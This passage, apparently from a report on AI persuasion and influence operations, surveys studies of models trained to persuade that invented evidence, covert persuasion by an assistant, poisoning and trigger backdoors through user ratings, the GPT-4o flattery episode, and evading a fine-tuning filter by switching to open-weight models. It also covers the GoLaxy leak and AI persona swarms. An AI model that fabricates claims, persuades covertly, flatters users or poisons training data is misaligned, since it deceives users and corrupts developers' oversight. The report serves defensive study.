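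Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger loss of honesty. They used trial records from 1674 to 1913 from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easy to spot. A larger model played the juror and output its probability of convicting after each of three speeches. The prosecutor's reward was the increase in that probability.

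The smallest model raised a juror's belief from 10% to about 59% before training and to 96% after it. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The model also invented more in two tasks it had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. Sound logical arguments were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from invented claims.

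The simulated juror heard only from the prosecutor and may have been easier to fool than a person, which could explain why making things up helped here but not in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. The training was also stronger, because reinforcement learning, unlike choosing among 12 drafts, can get a model to write replies it would almost never have written before.

Wei and colleagues got the best balance between honesty and persuasion by combining guidance on acceptable arguments, some honest examples and a penalty for misconduct. These measures could help an advertiser or charity that wants an honest model, but an attacker has no reason to use them.

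### Persuasion outside paid surveys

Sceptics object that people in these experiments were paid to talk to a chatbot about politics, which few would do otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues' results partly answer this objection. Their participants could stop after two turns and still receive the fee, but continued for seven on average. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the change that GPT-4o had produced also remained, so a shift of nine points would have shrunk to between three and four. The researchers measured this before they built the reward model, and it is not known whether the extra points from training also last.

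The best test of the objection is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an AI assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, one group's assistant secretly began arguing against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally, for instance in a conversation about jobs. Another group used the normal assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

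Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would correspond to a shift of about one percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation to a shift of about 21 points.

Part of the reason is that 40% of users never got to the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. A passing remark is also weaker than a sustained argument. Among people whose assistant did make its argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users also rated the assistant as more biased than the control group rated theirs, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

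Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which people are relatively easy to persuade, and they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. Both choices should have made the hidden persuasion more effective. But they only gave the model instructions, and a model trained on users' reactions might choose better moments and arguments. It still could not make people talk about a subject that does not interest them.

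The experiment is more like a company secretly steering its own assistant than an outside attacker using fake personas. Propagandists still face the same difficulty, because they first have to get strangers to talk about politics. Romance scammers mostly do not, since people who are lonely or in love want the conversation to continue, and users of the Chinese dating apps even paid for it.

### What an attacker would need

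An attacker who wanted to copy these methods would need data on the outcome they were after, because a model trained to change opinions may not be good at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask UK adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Telling the model to provide facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. The conversations mainly changed the opinions of people who disagreed, but they got signatures mainly from people who already agreed.

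In each study, a condition's effect on opinions did not correlate with its effect on signatures. The strategies differed little in how many signatures they produced, so the researchers could have missed a modest correlation. Still, a fraudster who trained a model on how much people say they trust a persona could not safely assume that payments would follow.

Payments respond to persuasion too. In the contest with human experts, models were more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting participants to donate real money to Save the Children. But because payments are rare, a fraudster needs many trials to learn from them. A common rule of thumb for comparing two versions of a message is:

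**recipients per version ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²**

Here p is the average success rate and d is the difference the sender wants to detect. Detecting a rise in clicks from 10% to 11% takes about 15,000 recipients per version, while detecting a rise in payments from 1 to 1.2 per 1,000 recipients takes about 440,000 per version. A reward model needs less data because it can combine what it learns from many different messages, but it still learns slowly from rare events. Even Meta trained its model on clicks because purchases were too infrequent, although most advertisers want purchases.

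A large scam compound probably sends enough opening messages to learn which ones get replies. It would have far less evidence about the final request for money, because each case takes weeks. Propagandists could pay people to take surveys, as the researchers did. If each conversation takes 15 minutes and participants are paid $12 an hour, the rate El and Zou paid, 56,283 conversations would cost about $170,000, which a government could easily afford. A simulated audience costs much less, but El and Zou's check on sales pitches is weak evidence that its preferences match those of real people, and there is no such check for propaganda.

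Computing power is a smaller obstacle. El and Zou's experiments took about 75 hours in total on a single graphics card. At $2 an hour, the price Czybik and colleagues assumed for their phishing experiment, this comes to $150, plus the charge for the simulated audience. More powerful cards cost more to rent, but the total would still be small.

The attacker also needs a suitable model. Choosing the best of several drafts works with any model that will write them, and commercial models will usually argue for a political position, as they did in all but one conversation in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning require access to the weights, or a company that offers training as a service. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on campaign speeches, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, but it accepted the sales pitches and social media posts.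 An attacker can avoid such checks by using an open-weight model. Changing a closed model without its developer's consent requires a less direct method, such as falsifying the ratings the developer trains it on.

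## Corrupting a model through user ratings

Submitting false ratings to a chatbot's developer is a form of data poisoning, which means planting bad examples in the material a model learns from. The Pravda network also poisons data, by publishing propaganda for web crawlers to collect.

### Why developers use ratings

Developers also pay annotators to judge answers, but annotators follow written guidelines and may not want what ordinary users want. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on its users' reactions instead. Meta AI chatbot users can attach a heart to an answer they like. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, but people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later.

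Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart from users. They then trained the chatbot to score well on this model and on two others that rated helpfulness and safety. In a test on real users, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained with none. Its tone was bubblier, and it scored lower for helpfulness. Too much weight on hearts could also produce a model that kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!"

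Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model sometimes penalised the chatbot for refusing unsafe requests. The researchers tried to filter out the ratings responsible, but this helped little. They eventually left adversarial examples in the data and relied on the safety reward model to counteract them. That may work against ratings that reward dangerous instructions, but a safety model is unlikely to penalise a politely worded false claim about a company.

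### How approval changes a model

Meta used a separate reward model, but developers can also train a language model on ratings directly. The best-known method comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and most researchers call it DPO. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that a person approved and one that the person rejected. Training minimises the average of this quantity over all the pairs:

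**loss = −log σ( β log [π(A) ÷ π₀(A)] − β log [π(R) ÷ π₀(R)] )**

A is the approved answer and R the rejected one. π(A) is the probability that the model in training would give answer A to the prompt, and π₀(A) is the same probability for the original model. A higher β keeps the model in training closer to the original. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) is the Bradley–Terry formula that Meta's ad researchers used to compare two texts. Here an answer's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio π ÷ π₀ for that answer.

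At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls only if A becomes more likely relative to R. With a β of 0.1, doubling A's probability and halving R's lowers the loss to 0.63. Training therefore shifts probability towards approved answers, whether or not they are true. It makes the largest adjustments for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

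The adjustments change weights that the model uses for every conversation, so one person's approval can affect the answers other people get to similar questions.

Chatbot users usually rate single answers, not pairs. A related method, KTO, uses these single ratings to make answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely, again relative to the original model.

### What a dishonest user can achieve

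Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether an ordinary user could exploit this kind of training. Their attacker can write prompts and rate answers, but cannot write the answers or edit the training data. But a language model's answers vary, so the attacker can word requests so that the model sometimes gives a false answer, then approve the false ones.

The researchers mainly used Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, and checked their results on another model of similar size. They trained it with KTO on 2,000 records, of which 200 (10%) were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preferences. The attacks aimed to make the model present a made-up animal as real, spread false financial news, or write code with a known security flaw.

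To find an upper bound, Hillel and colleagues first put false answers, marked as approved, directly into the training data. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of answers to open questions. Its score on a short test of general ability barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%. An insider or a hacker could alter the training data this way, but an ordinary user could not.

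An ordinary user achieved much less with the same number of poisoned records:

| Aim of the attack | False or insecure option chosen in multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the method | Model went back to its earlier answers |
| False financial news | 80.7% | Model went back to its earlier answers |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% of solutions insecure |

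Before the attack, the model chose the false claim about the animal 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time. The increases are large, but each question had only two options, so a rate of 51% is close to chance. People also tend to ask chatbots open questions, and the false facts rarely appeared in answers to those. Even in a preliminary run where 5,000 of the 10,000 records were poisoned, they appeared in only 16% of answers.

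The gap between 93% and almost nothing probably comes from the strange requests an attacker has to make as an ordinary user. The model learns to give the false answer partly in response to those requests, but an innocent user asks the question plainly.

Insecure code was an exception. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the model could already write it, so the ratings only had to shift it from one familiar way of coding to another, while the made-up animal was new. If they are right, false ratings are more dangerous for reinforcing existing bad behaviour than for planting new facts.

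The training method also affects the results. When the researchers repeated the experiment on the made-up animal with DPO, they reported 11% on multiple choice and 5% on open questions. These effects are far smaller than those under KTO, although the researchers describe them as comparable.

### Earlier attackers had more control

Previous studies of poisoned preference data assumed a more powerful attacker. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), the attacker is a paid annotator who adds a secret trigger word to prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. If the attack works, anyone who knows the word can get harmful answers from a model that otherwise behaves normally.

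Poisoning 0.5% of the annotations reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But a language model trained with the reward model reliably learned the triggered behaviour only when about 5% of the annotations were poisoned. Using a separate reward model, as Meta does, may therefore give some protection.

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, found that poisoning 1–5% of a dataset was enough to make a model mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, more often and in a chosen tone. In most of their experiments, one round of training with the poisoned reward model at least doubled these mentions. Their attacker wrote both the answers and the preferences, with help from another language model. Poisoning 1% also meant adding a large number of records, 3,500 pairs to a dataset of about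 349,000.

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) successfully attacked DPO by poisoning only 0.5% of the data, or about 212 records. Their attacker used a trigger and picked the most influential records using a model trained on the clean data, which an ordinary user could not do. Without a trigger, the attack had to poison 25% of the data to match what random poisoning achieved with 50%. Hillel and colleagues needed far less without a trigger, probably because they changed the answers to a few narrow questions rather than how the model responded to harmful requests in general.

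### Whether honest ratings dilute false ones

Two hundred false ratings are 10% of a pool of 2,000 but only 0.02% of a pool of a million. If success depends on the share of false ratings, a large developer faces little risk, because an attacker would need 100,000 of them in a pool of a million to match the experiment. If it depends on the number, 200 might still be enough.

Recent evidence suggests that the success of poisoning depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The researchers planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on every size with 250, even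 though the largest models learned from over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to training on ratings. They taught a Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean records from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Hillel and colleagues report something similar for false financial news. Their model still chose the false claim 73% of the time when 1% of the records were poisoned.

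*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can make an attack stronger. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

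They attribute the effect to the contrast the clean lists provide. If every list in training comes with the name Michael, nothing indicates that the name matters. Once other names appear with ordinary lists, the name is the obvious difference between the two kinds of data, and the model connects the German with Michael. The effect needed a minimum number of poisoned lists, and adding unrelated material weakened it.

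These results may not apply to ratings, because neither Souly and colleagues nor Clarke and colleagues trained on them, and their main experiments relied on a trigger. Clean data rarely contains the trigger, so it does little to counteract the attack. But when an attack without a trigger targets a common question, such as one about interest rates, thousands of honest users may approve correct answers, and their ratings counteract the attacker's. A question that hardly anyone else asks is a better target for the attacker, as it is for propagandists who exploit data voids on the web.

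A real pool of ratings also covers topics from recipes to relationship advice, most of them unrelated to any one false claim. The result on unrelated material suggests that this variety offers some protection. But honest ratings are scarce. At the rate Meta observed, honest users give 200 hearts in about 200,000 messages, while an attacker can rate every suitable answer.

There is therefore strong evidence that a developer is not safe just because false ratings make up a small share of the total. The evidence that 200 false ratings could corrupt a pool of a million is weaker, because the largest pool in which Hillel and colleagues report testing the attack held roughly 10,000 records.

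### Commercial chatbots

Companies collect ratings for training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, people who have opted out of training can still choose to rate answers, and if they do, the whole conversation may be used for training. Anthropic keeps rated conversations for up to five years and may train on them.

Outsiders know much less about how companies use the ratings. An attacker's chances depend on how many ratings a company uses, how it filters them and how much weight it gives them relative to other training signals. Meta's researchers published some of these details, but Hillel and colleagues note that they could not evaluate the safeguards of commercial systems. They did test the first step, getting a model to produce the false answer, on GPT-5, which gave it 43% of the time when they prompted it as the attacker would. An attacker could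 therefore have obtained false answers to approve from a leading model of 2025, but the researchers could not find out whether approving them would have changed the model.

Attackers have already used false ratings against other products. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammers who reported huge numbers of their own emails as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers stood to gain because a weaker filter would deliver more of their email. The reward for making a chatbot repeat one false claim is less certain, except perhaps for stock manipulators, advertisers and propagandists.

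### The flattering version of GPT-4o

User ratings can change how a major product behaves even without an attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's instructions in response on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

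OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

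The episode is good evidence that ratings can influence what a widely used chatbot does. But a very large number of honest users were pushing it in the same direction, so the episode is only weak evidence that a few hundred false ratings could have such an influence.

It is more worrying because it exposed a weakness in testing. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Testing that missed a change in tone across millions of conversations could easily miss a false answer to one obscure question.

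### Defences

Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user can contribute to the training data. With a limit of five ratings per account, an attacker who needs 200 would have to use 40 accounts. Honest users would lose little, because at Meta's average rate a person would send about 5,000 messages before giving five hearts. But Bursztein warns that such limits encourage attackers to buy or create fake accounts, so they make an attack harder without preventing it.

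Privacy rules can make these limits harder to enforce. Anthropic separates ratings from the user's ID before using them, which protects the user but makes it harder to notice later that 200 ratings came from one person. A company can avoid the conflict by counting each user's ratings before it removes the ID.

Anomaly detection looks for unusual patterns, such as a burst of approvals for the same rare claim. It should work fairly well against a crude version of the attack by Hillel and colleagues, because the requests are odd and repetitive. Baumgärtner and colleagues found detection ineffective against their own attack, but their attacker could write natural answers to ordinary prompts. An ordinary user has less freedom to disguise an attack, though a language model could help by varying the requests. Checking records one at a time is not enough, because in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues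 the poisoned lists looked harmless and did nothing by themselves.

Developers can also limit what a model learns from ratings. A thumbs-up is reasonable evidence that someone liked an answer's tone or format but poor evidence that a factual claim is true, since most users ask because they don't know the answer. A developer could therefore have people or another model check any new factual claim in an approved answer before training on it. This would catch an invented animal or a false report of a market crash. Checking would be expensive for a million ratings, and hardest for obscure claims with few reliable sources, which an attacker would prefer. Insecure code is easier to check, because software can scan for known flaws.

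Bursztein suggests comparing the new model with the old one on the same inputs before release, and requiring it to pass a fixed set of tests. General tests alone won't reveal this kind of attack, as the scores of 62.9% and 63.2% show. The developer has to ask about the subject the attacker chose. One way to find that subject is to put questions from the rated conversations to both models in plain wording and review any answer whose facts have changed. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the user tests looked good.

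## GoLaxy: a system sold as combining profiling, fake personas and adaptation

The operations described so far mostly exploited one strength of generative models at a time. DC Weekly used them to produce content in volume, for example, and EvilTokens used them to fit emails to the victims' work. GoLaxy, a Beijing company that says it uses AI to analyse public opinion, advertised a single system that would collect data on people, build psychological profiles of them, talk to them through fake personas, and adjust to their responses. Outsiders know about the system from 399 pages of leaked internal documents.

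### The leak

A security researcher sent the documents, nearly all in Mandarin, to Vanderbilt University in April 2025, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025). The recipient was Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official (not the Goldstein of the 2023 propaganda study). He asked Brett Benson, a political scientist and colleague who speaks Mandarin, to help. Benson was "very skeptical" at first, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*.

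Goldstein and Benson described the material that August in a *New York Times* essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025). They later made the archive public on a Vanderbilt web page, *The GoLaxy Documents*.

Axios reported in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that it could not verify the documents, which were not yet public. Evidence that they are genuine has grown since. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, attributes four social media accounts to GoLaxy, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). Engineers whose names and photographs appear in the documents had followed or befriended two of these accounts, and a forger could hardly have arranged that. Even if the documents are genuine, their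 claims may be exaggerated.

### What the company claimed

GoLaxy called its product the GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System. It has four parts. The first monitors political news and the mood on social media. The second identifies the key people in a debate. The third writes posts, rewrites them in several styles and tailors them to particular audiences. The fourth publishes them on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms through hundreds of fake accounts, which operators control from one dashboard.

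Workers in scam compounds had been tailoring messages to individuals by hand for years when Goldstein said, in Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025), that this "hasn't been done before". The claim may be true of state propaganda.

GoLaxy's team apparently wrote the pitch for leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state body whose computing institute founded the company, so it had good reason to try to impress them. *Inside China’s Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) quotes one document as claiming that the technology "has already produced certain political effects", a phrase vague enough to cover almost any result.

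The documents also list clients, including China's internet regulator, its Taiwan Affairs Office and a military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan, but a client list does not show what each client bought. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes a large Chinese industry that mostly sells courts, hospitals, universities and local governments software for monitoring domestic complaints. Military and intelligence units rarely publish details of their purchases, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them paid for fake personas.

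### What it collected

The best-known claim about GoLaxy is that it had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. Sources disagree about the 117. The Record says they were all Republicans. The Online Citizen, reporting Doublethink Lab's analysis, says the system held data on all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023 and had 535 voting members. Because the number 117 appears in both accounts, one is probably a misreading of the other. If Doublethink Lab's version is correct, the collection was larger than most reports suggest, but older and less selective.

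The Taiwanese data was much more extensive. It included 170 detailed files on politicians, profiles of over 5,000 social media accounts and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person in Taiwan. The household records came from closed databases.

However, much of this is biographical data and political sorting, not psychological profiling. The files on Taiwanese politicians list party, career, birthplace, education and religion. Another project was to sort people in the news into hardliners, friendly figures, swing figures and neutral ones, with at least 1,000 in each group. The Online Citizen describes this as a plan, while Global Taiwan Institute's *Why Taiwan’s 2026 Local Elections Will be Key to PRC Cognitive Warfare* treats it as something GoLaxy did. The four groups are useful for deciding whom to attack or court, but of little help in working out how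 to persuade a particular person.

### What it is known to have used

Goldstein and Benson wrote that GoLaxy "has already deployed its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan", but the evidence for this is weaker than their wording implies.

In Hong Kong, the company claimed to have searched 180,000 Twitter accounts around the time of the 2020 national security law, which suppressed political dissent. It said it found about 3,000 key participants and more than 100 opinion leaders. According to Goldstein and Benson, the documents say it then used fake profiles to "correct" what it regarded as lies. This is GoLaxy's own account of its success, and nobody has published the posts.

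The documents on Taiwan mainly show monitoring and advice. A weekly report covered 634,448 items of online content from the end of November 2023, shortly before the presidential election of January 2024. In December GoLaxy recommended messages that could exploit divisions between Taiwan's parties and also recommended using bot networks. Goldstein and Benson say GoLaxy "most likely supplied" information on political trends. None of this establishes that GoLaxy ran bots itself or that anyone followed its advice.

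News reports often describe the system as personas powered by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a year after the Taiwanese election and more than four years after the Hong Kong law. GoLaxy could have used an earlier model in Taiwan, but the personas it claimed to have used in 2020 cannot be the fluent, adaptive ones described in the 2025 reports.

That leaves the four accounts that Doublethink Lab traced. Ohlberg reports that the fake accounts in GoLaxy's files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Such accounts are unlikely to have had much of an audience. The four are also a biased sample, because researchers find badly hidden accounts first and cannot list a persona that they haven't linked to GoLaxy. The company's own engineers exposed two of the four.

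### The denial and later findings

GoLaxy said that it provides business intelligence and denied having built a bot network or tools for psychologically profiling individuals. It also denied answering to any government body or providing technical support for activities in Hong Kong or Taiwan. It told the *New York Times* that its products were "mainly based on open-source data" and that it had not specially collected data on US officials.

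Several facts count against the denial. When the newspaper asked for comment, pages began to disappear from GoLaxy's website, including a section on its government relationships. Defense One mentions a deleted blog post about pitching the company's AI tools to senior police and security officials. The 23 million household records came from closed databases, so they are hard to describe as open-source data, although the company's word "mainly" allows for some exceptions.

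In January 2026, Taiwan's main intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, reported that Chinese state bodies use technology companies to gather data on Taiwanese politicians for targeted propaganda. California Insider's *China Employs Government-Civilian Partnership in Cognitive Warfare Targeting Taiwan, Report Says* says the Bureau named GoLaxy. The archive was already public by then, so the Bureau may have relied partly on it.

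Ohlberg found that GoLaxy is fairly typical of its industry. That makes the leak more important, because many competitors sell similar products, but also less alarming, because most of those products still depend on people. The leaked documents discuss the company's limited funding and its trouble creating fake accounts on Facebook.

Some of the people studying GoLaxy also have their own interests. The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that Doublethink Lab has ties to Taiwan's governing Democratic Progressive Party, the main target of Chinese campaigns. Goldstein and Benson work at an institute for national security and used their essay to call for government action. These interests don't make their findings wrong, and anyone who reads Mandarin can now check the findings against the archive.

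### Five criteria for an AI swarm

In a 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. Some of these properties have been claimed for GoLaxy's system but not demonstrated.

| Property | What GoLaxy described | What is known in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identities and memory | Each persona has one device, a stable internet address and a fixed time zone | Some accounts exist; no evidence of memory |
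| Shared aims with varied tone and content | A central dashboard and several rewrites of each draft | Too few known accounts to judge |
| Adaptation in real time to people and platforms | Personas that converse and adjust to users | No published example |
| Little human supervision | Experiments with automatic comments, reposts and likes | Mostly at the testing stage |
| Ability to work across platforms | Accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and elsewhere | Difficulty creating accounts on Facebook |

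The second and fifth properties do least to distinguish a swarm from older propaganda, because people with a spreadsheet can coordinate accounts on several platforms. Adaptation and independence from human operators would make a swarm new, but the evidence for GoLaxy is weakest on these two points. Goldstein and Benson acknowledge in The Salt Lake Tribune that the documents contain no specific examples of personas' conversations. One project called for at least 100 personas that could speak Mandarin, Taiwanese and English, but in ten scripted scenarios, which is close to the opposite of real-time adaptation.

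GoLaxy therefore better fits the category of a centrally managed network of synthetic personas, which Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) describe in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*. They found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and they expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first.

The missing pieces are technically feasible. The Chinese studio behind the dating apps ran AI personas that acted more independently, and so more like a swarm, than any GoLaxy is known to have run. But the studio owned the apps, so nobody was trying to delete its personas. GoLaxy has to place its personas on platforms that look for fake accounts. Making each persona behave like a separate person with a separate device helps it survive, but the extra work offsets part of what the company saves on writing.

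### Vast numbers of small tests

Schroeder and colleagues also predict that swarms may improve themselves by running "millions of micro-A/B tests". In an A/B test, the sender shows one version of a message to some people and another to others, then keeps the one that does better. A swarm could do this continuously, copying successful wording from one persona to all the others without waiting for a person to review the results.

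Schroeder and colleagues project that swarms "may" do this if they get enough signals from the audience. Neither they nor the GoLaxy documents describe a campaign that has done it.

The condition about signals is demanding. Suppose that 2% of the people who see a post react to it, and a swarm is testing whether new wording would raise this to 2.2%. By the rule of thumb used earlier for comparing messages, it would have to show each version to about 82,000 people. A hundred personas, each reaching 500 people a day, would need more than three days for that one test, and a million such tests would need over 160 billion views. Large differences are much easier to detect. If the new wording doubled the rate to 4%, about 1,200 views per version would be enough.

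So a swarm could quickly discard bad messages, but perfecting good ones would be difficult. Faster models do not help, because human attention is the scarce resource. A reward model or a simulated audience would reduce the number of views needed, but the swarm would still be learning what gets a reaction rather than what changes someone's vote.

### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

University of Zurich researchers ran the closest thing to a field test of tailored personas. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from fake accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, without telling its users or moderators. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

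The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the model was given only the post. For tailored replies, another model first predicted the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views from earlier posts. The third kind came from a model fine-tuned on past comments that had won deltas. The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them. Some were written as if by someone whose personal history suited the argument, such as a rape survivor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

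The researchers' unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), gives these success rates:

| Kind of comment | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| Tailored to the author | 18% |
| Generic | 17% |
| Fine-tuned on successful comments | 9% |
| Ordinary users' comments | about 3% |

Only the first three rows come from a randomised comparison, and they offer little support for GoLaxy's sales pitch. Tailoring to a guess about who the author was added about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. This small gain and the fine-tuned model's weak performance both match what Hackenburg and colleagues found in political conversations.

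The advantage over ordinary users, which attracted most of the attention, is less certain. People on the forum write jokes, quick objections and late replies that nobody expects to win a delta, while every AI comment was a full attempt to persuade. A fairer test would have paid skilled people to answer a random share of the same posts. A delta is also easy to give, comes from someone who has just asked for counterarguments, and doesn't show that the new opinion lasted.

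According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. This is worrying because these people were used to examining arguments closely. But Reddit said it had detected many of the fake accounts, which suggests that GoLaxy's difficulty with accounts is a real obstacle.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. The moderators made it public in April 2025 and complained to the university that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments and that nobody had agreed to take part. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning,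 Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

The results have therefore never gone through peer review. They are reasonable evidence that AI personas can take part in a busy forum for months and win approval there, but they only weakly support the claim that AI is six times as persuasive as people. They give no reason to think that profiling caused the success.

### Taiwan in 2026

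Taiwan held local elections on 28 November 2026, its first island-wide vote for public office since GoLaxy's documents became public. Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026) says that just before the vote, Vanderbilt researchers reported that China was using AI-generated personas to promote pro-Beijing views. AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026) reports that Taiwanese officials had already flagged nearly 2,700 suspected China-linked accounts on Threads, Meta's text-based platform, to the company. This is better evidence of AI personas in use than the GoLaxy archive provides. But showing that an account is fake, or even Chinese, doesn't establish that it belongs to GoLaxy or that it persuaded anyone.

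The National Security Bureau's totals are rising as well. It counted 45,590 fake accounts in 2025, up from 28,216 the year before, and 2.314 million pieces of disinformation, up from 2.159 million, according to Taipei Times (2026). Accounts grew by 62% and content by 7%, so the number of items per account fell from about 77 to 51. That would happen if operators were replacing crude bots with more lifelike personas that post less, as Ohlberg says GoLaxy tried to do. It could also mean that the Bureau got better at finding accounts that post little.

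Content then grew much faster. AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026) reports over 2.5 million disputed or false items in the first nine months of 2026, up about 48%.

None of these figures measures influence. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Defense One that it "remains unclear" whether AI increases the impact of such operations. China has long struggled to get foreigners to engage with its propaganda, and Russia's 2016 campaign had no measurable effect on opinions.

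A telephone survey by Doublethink Lab found that people who got their information from influencers and fan pages, which Chinese campaigns target heavily, were more likely to agree with China-linked rumours, as were supporters of the opposition parties. The Foreign Policy Research Institute calls the correlation strong but accepts that it does not show cause. People who already distrust the government may choose those sources and believe those rumours.

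But persuasion may not be the main aim. Ohlberg points out that even simple bot networks can silence people by flooding a discussion or reporting their posts in bulk, neither of which requires a psychological profile. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks China cares less about promoting any one story than about making Taiwanese people distrust their government and each other. Experts quoted in *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) agree that disinformation can erode trust in democracy even if it does not directly influence voters.

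Schroeder and colleagues warn that some attackers may even welcome exposure, because people who know that fake personas exist can dismiss real opponents as fakes. A mild version of this occurred in Taipei without help from China. Chew reports that in mid-October a Taiwanese politician insinuated that people posting in support of Puma Shen, the governing party's candidate for mayor, were paid propagandists. Shen has ties to Doublethink Lab and has testified about Chinese disinformation.

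## Sexualised images of real people and the European ban

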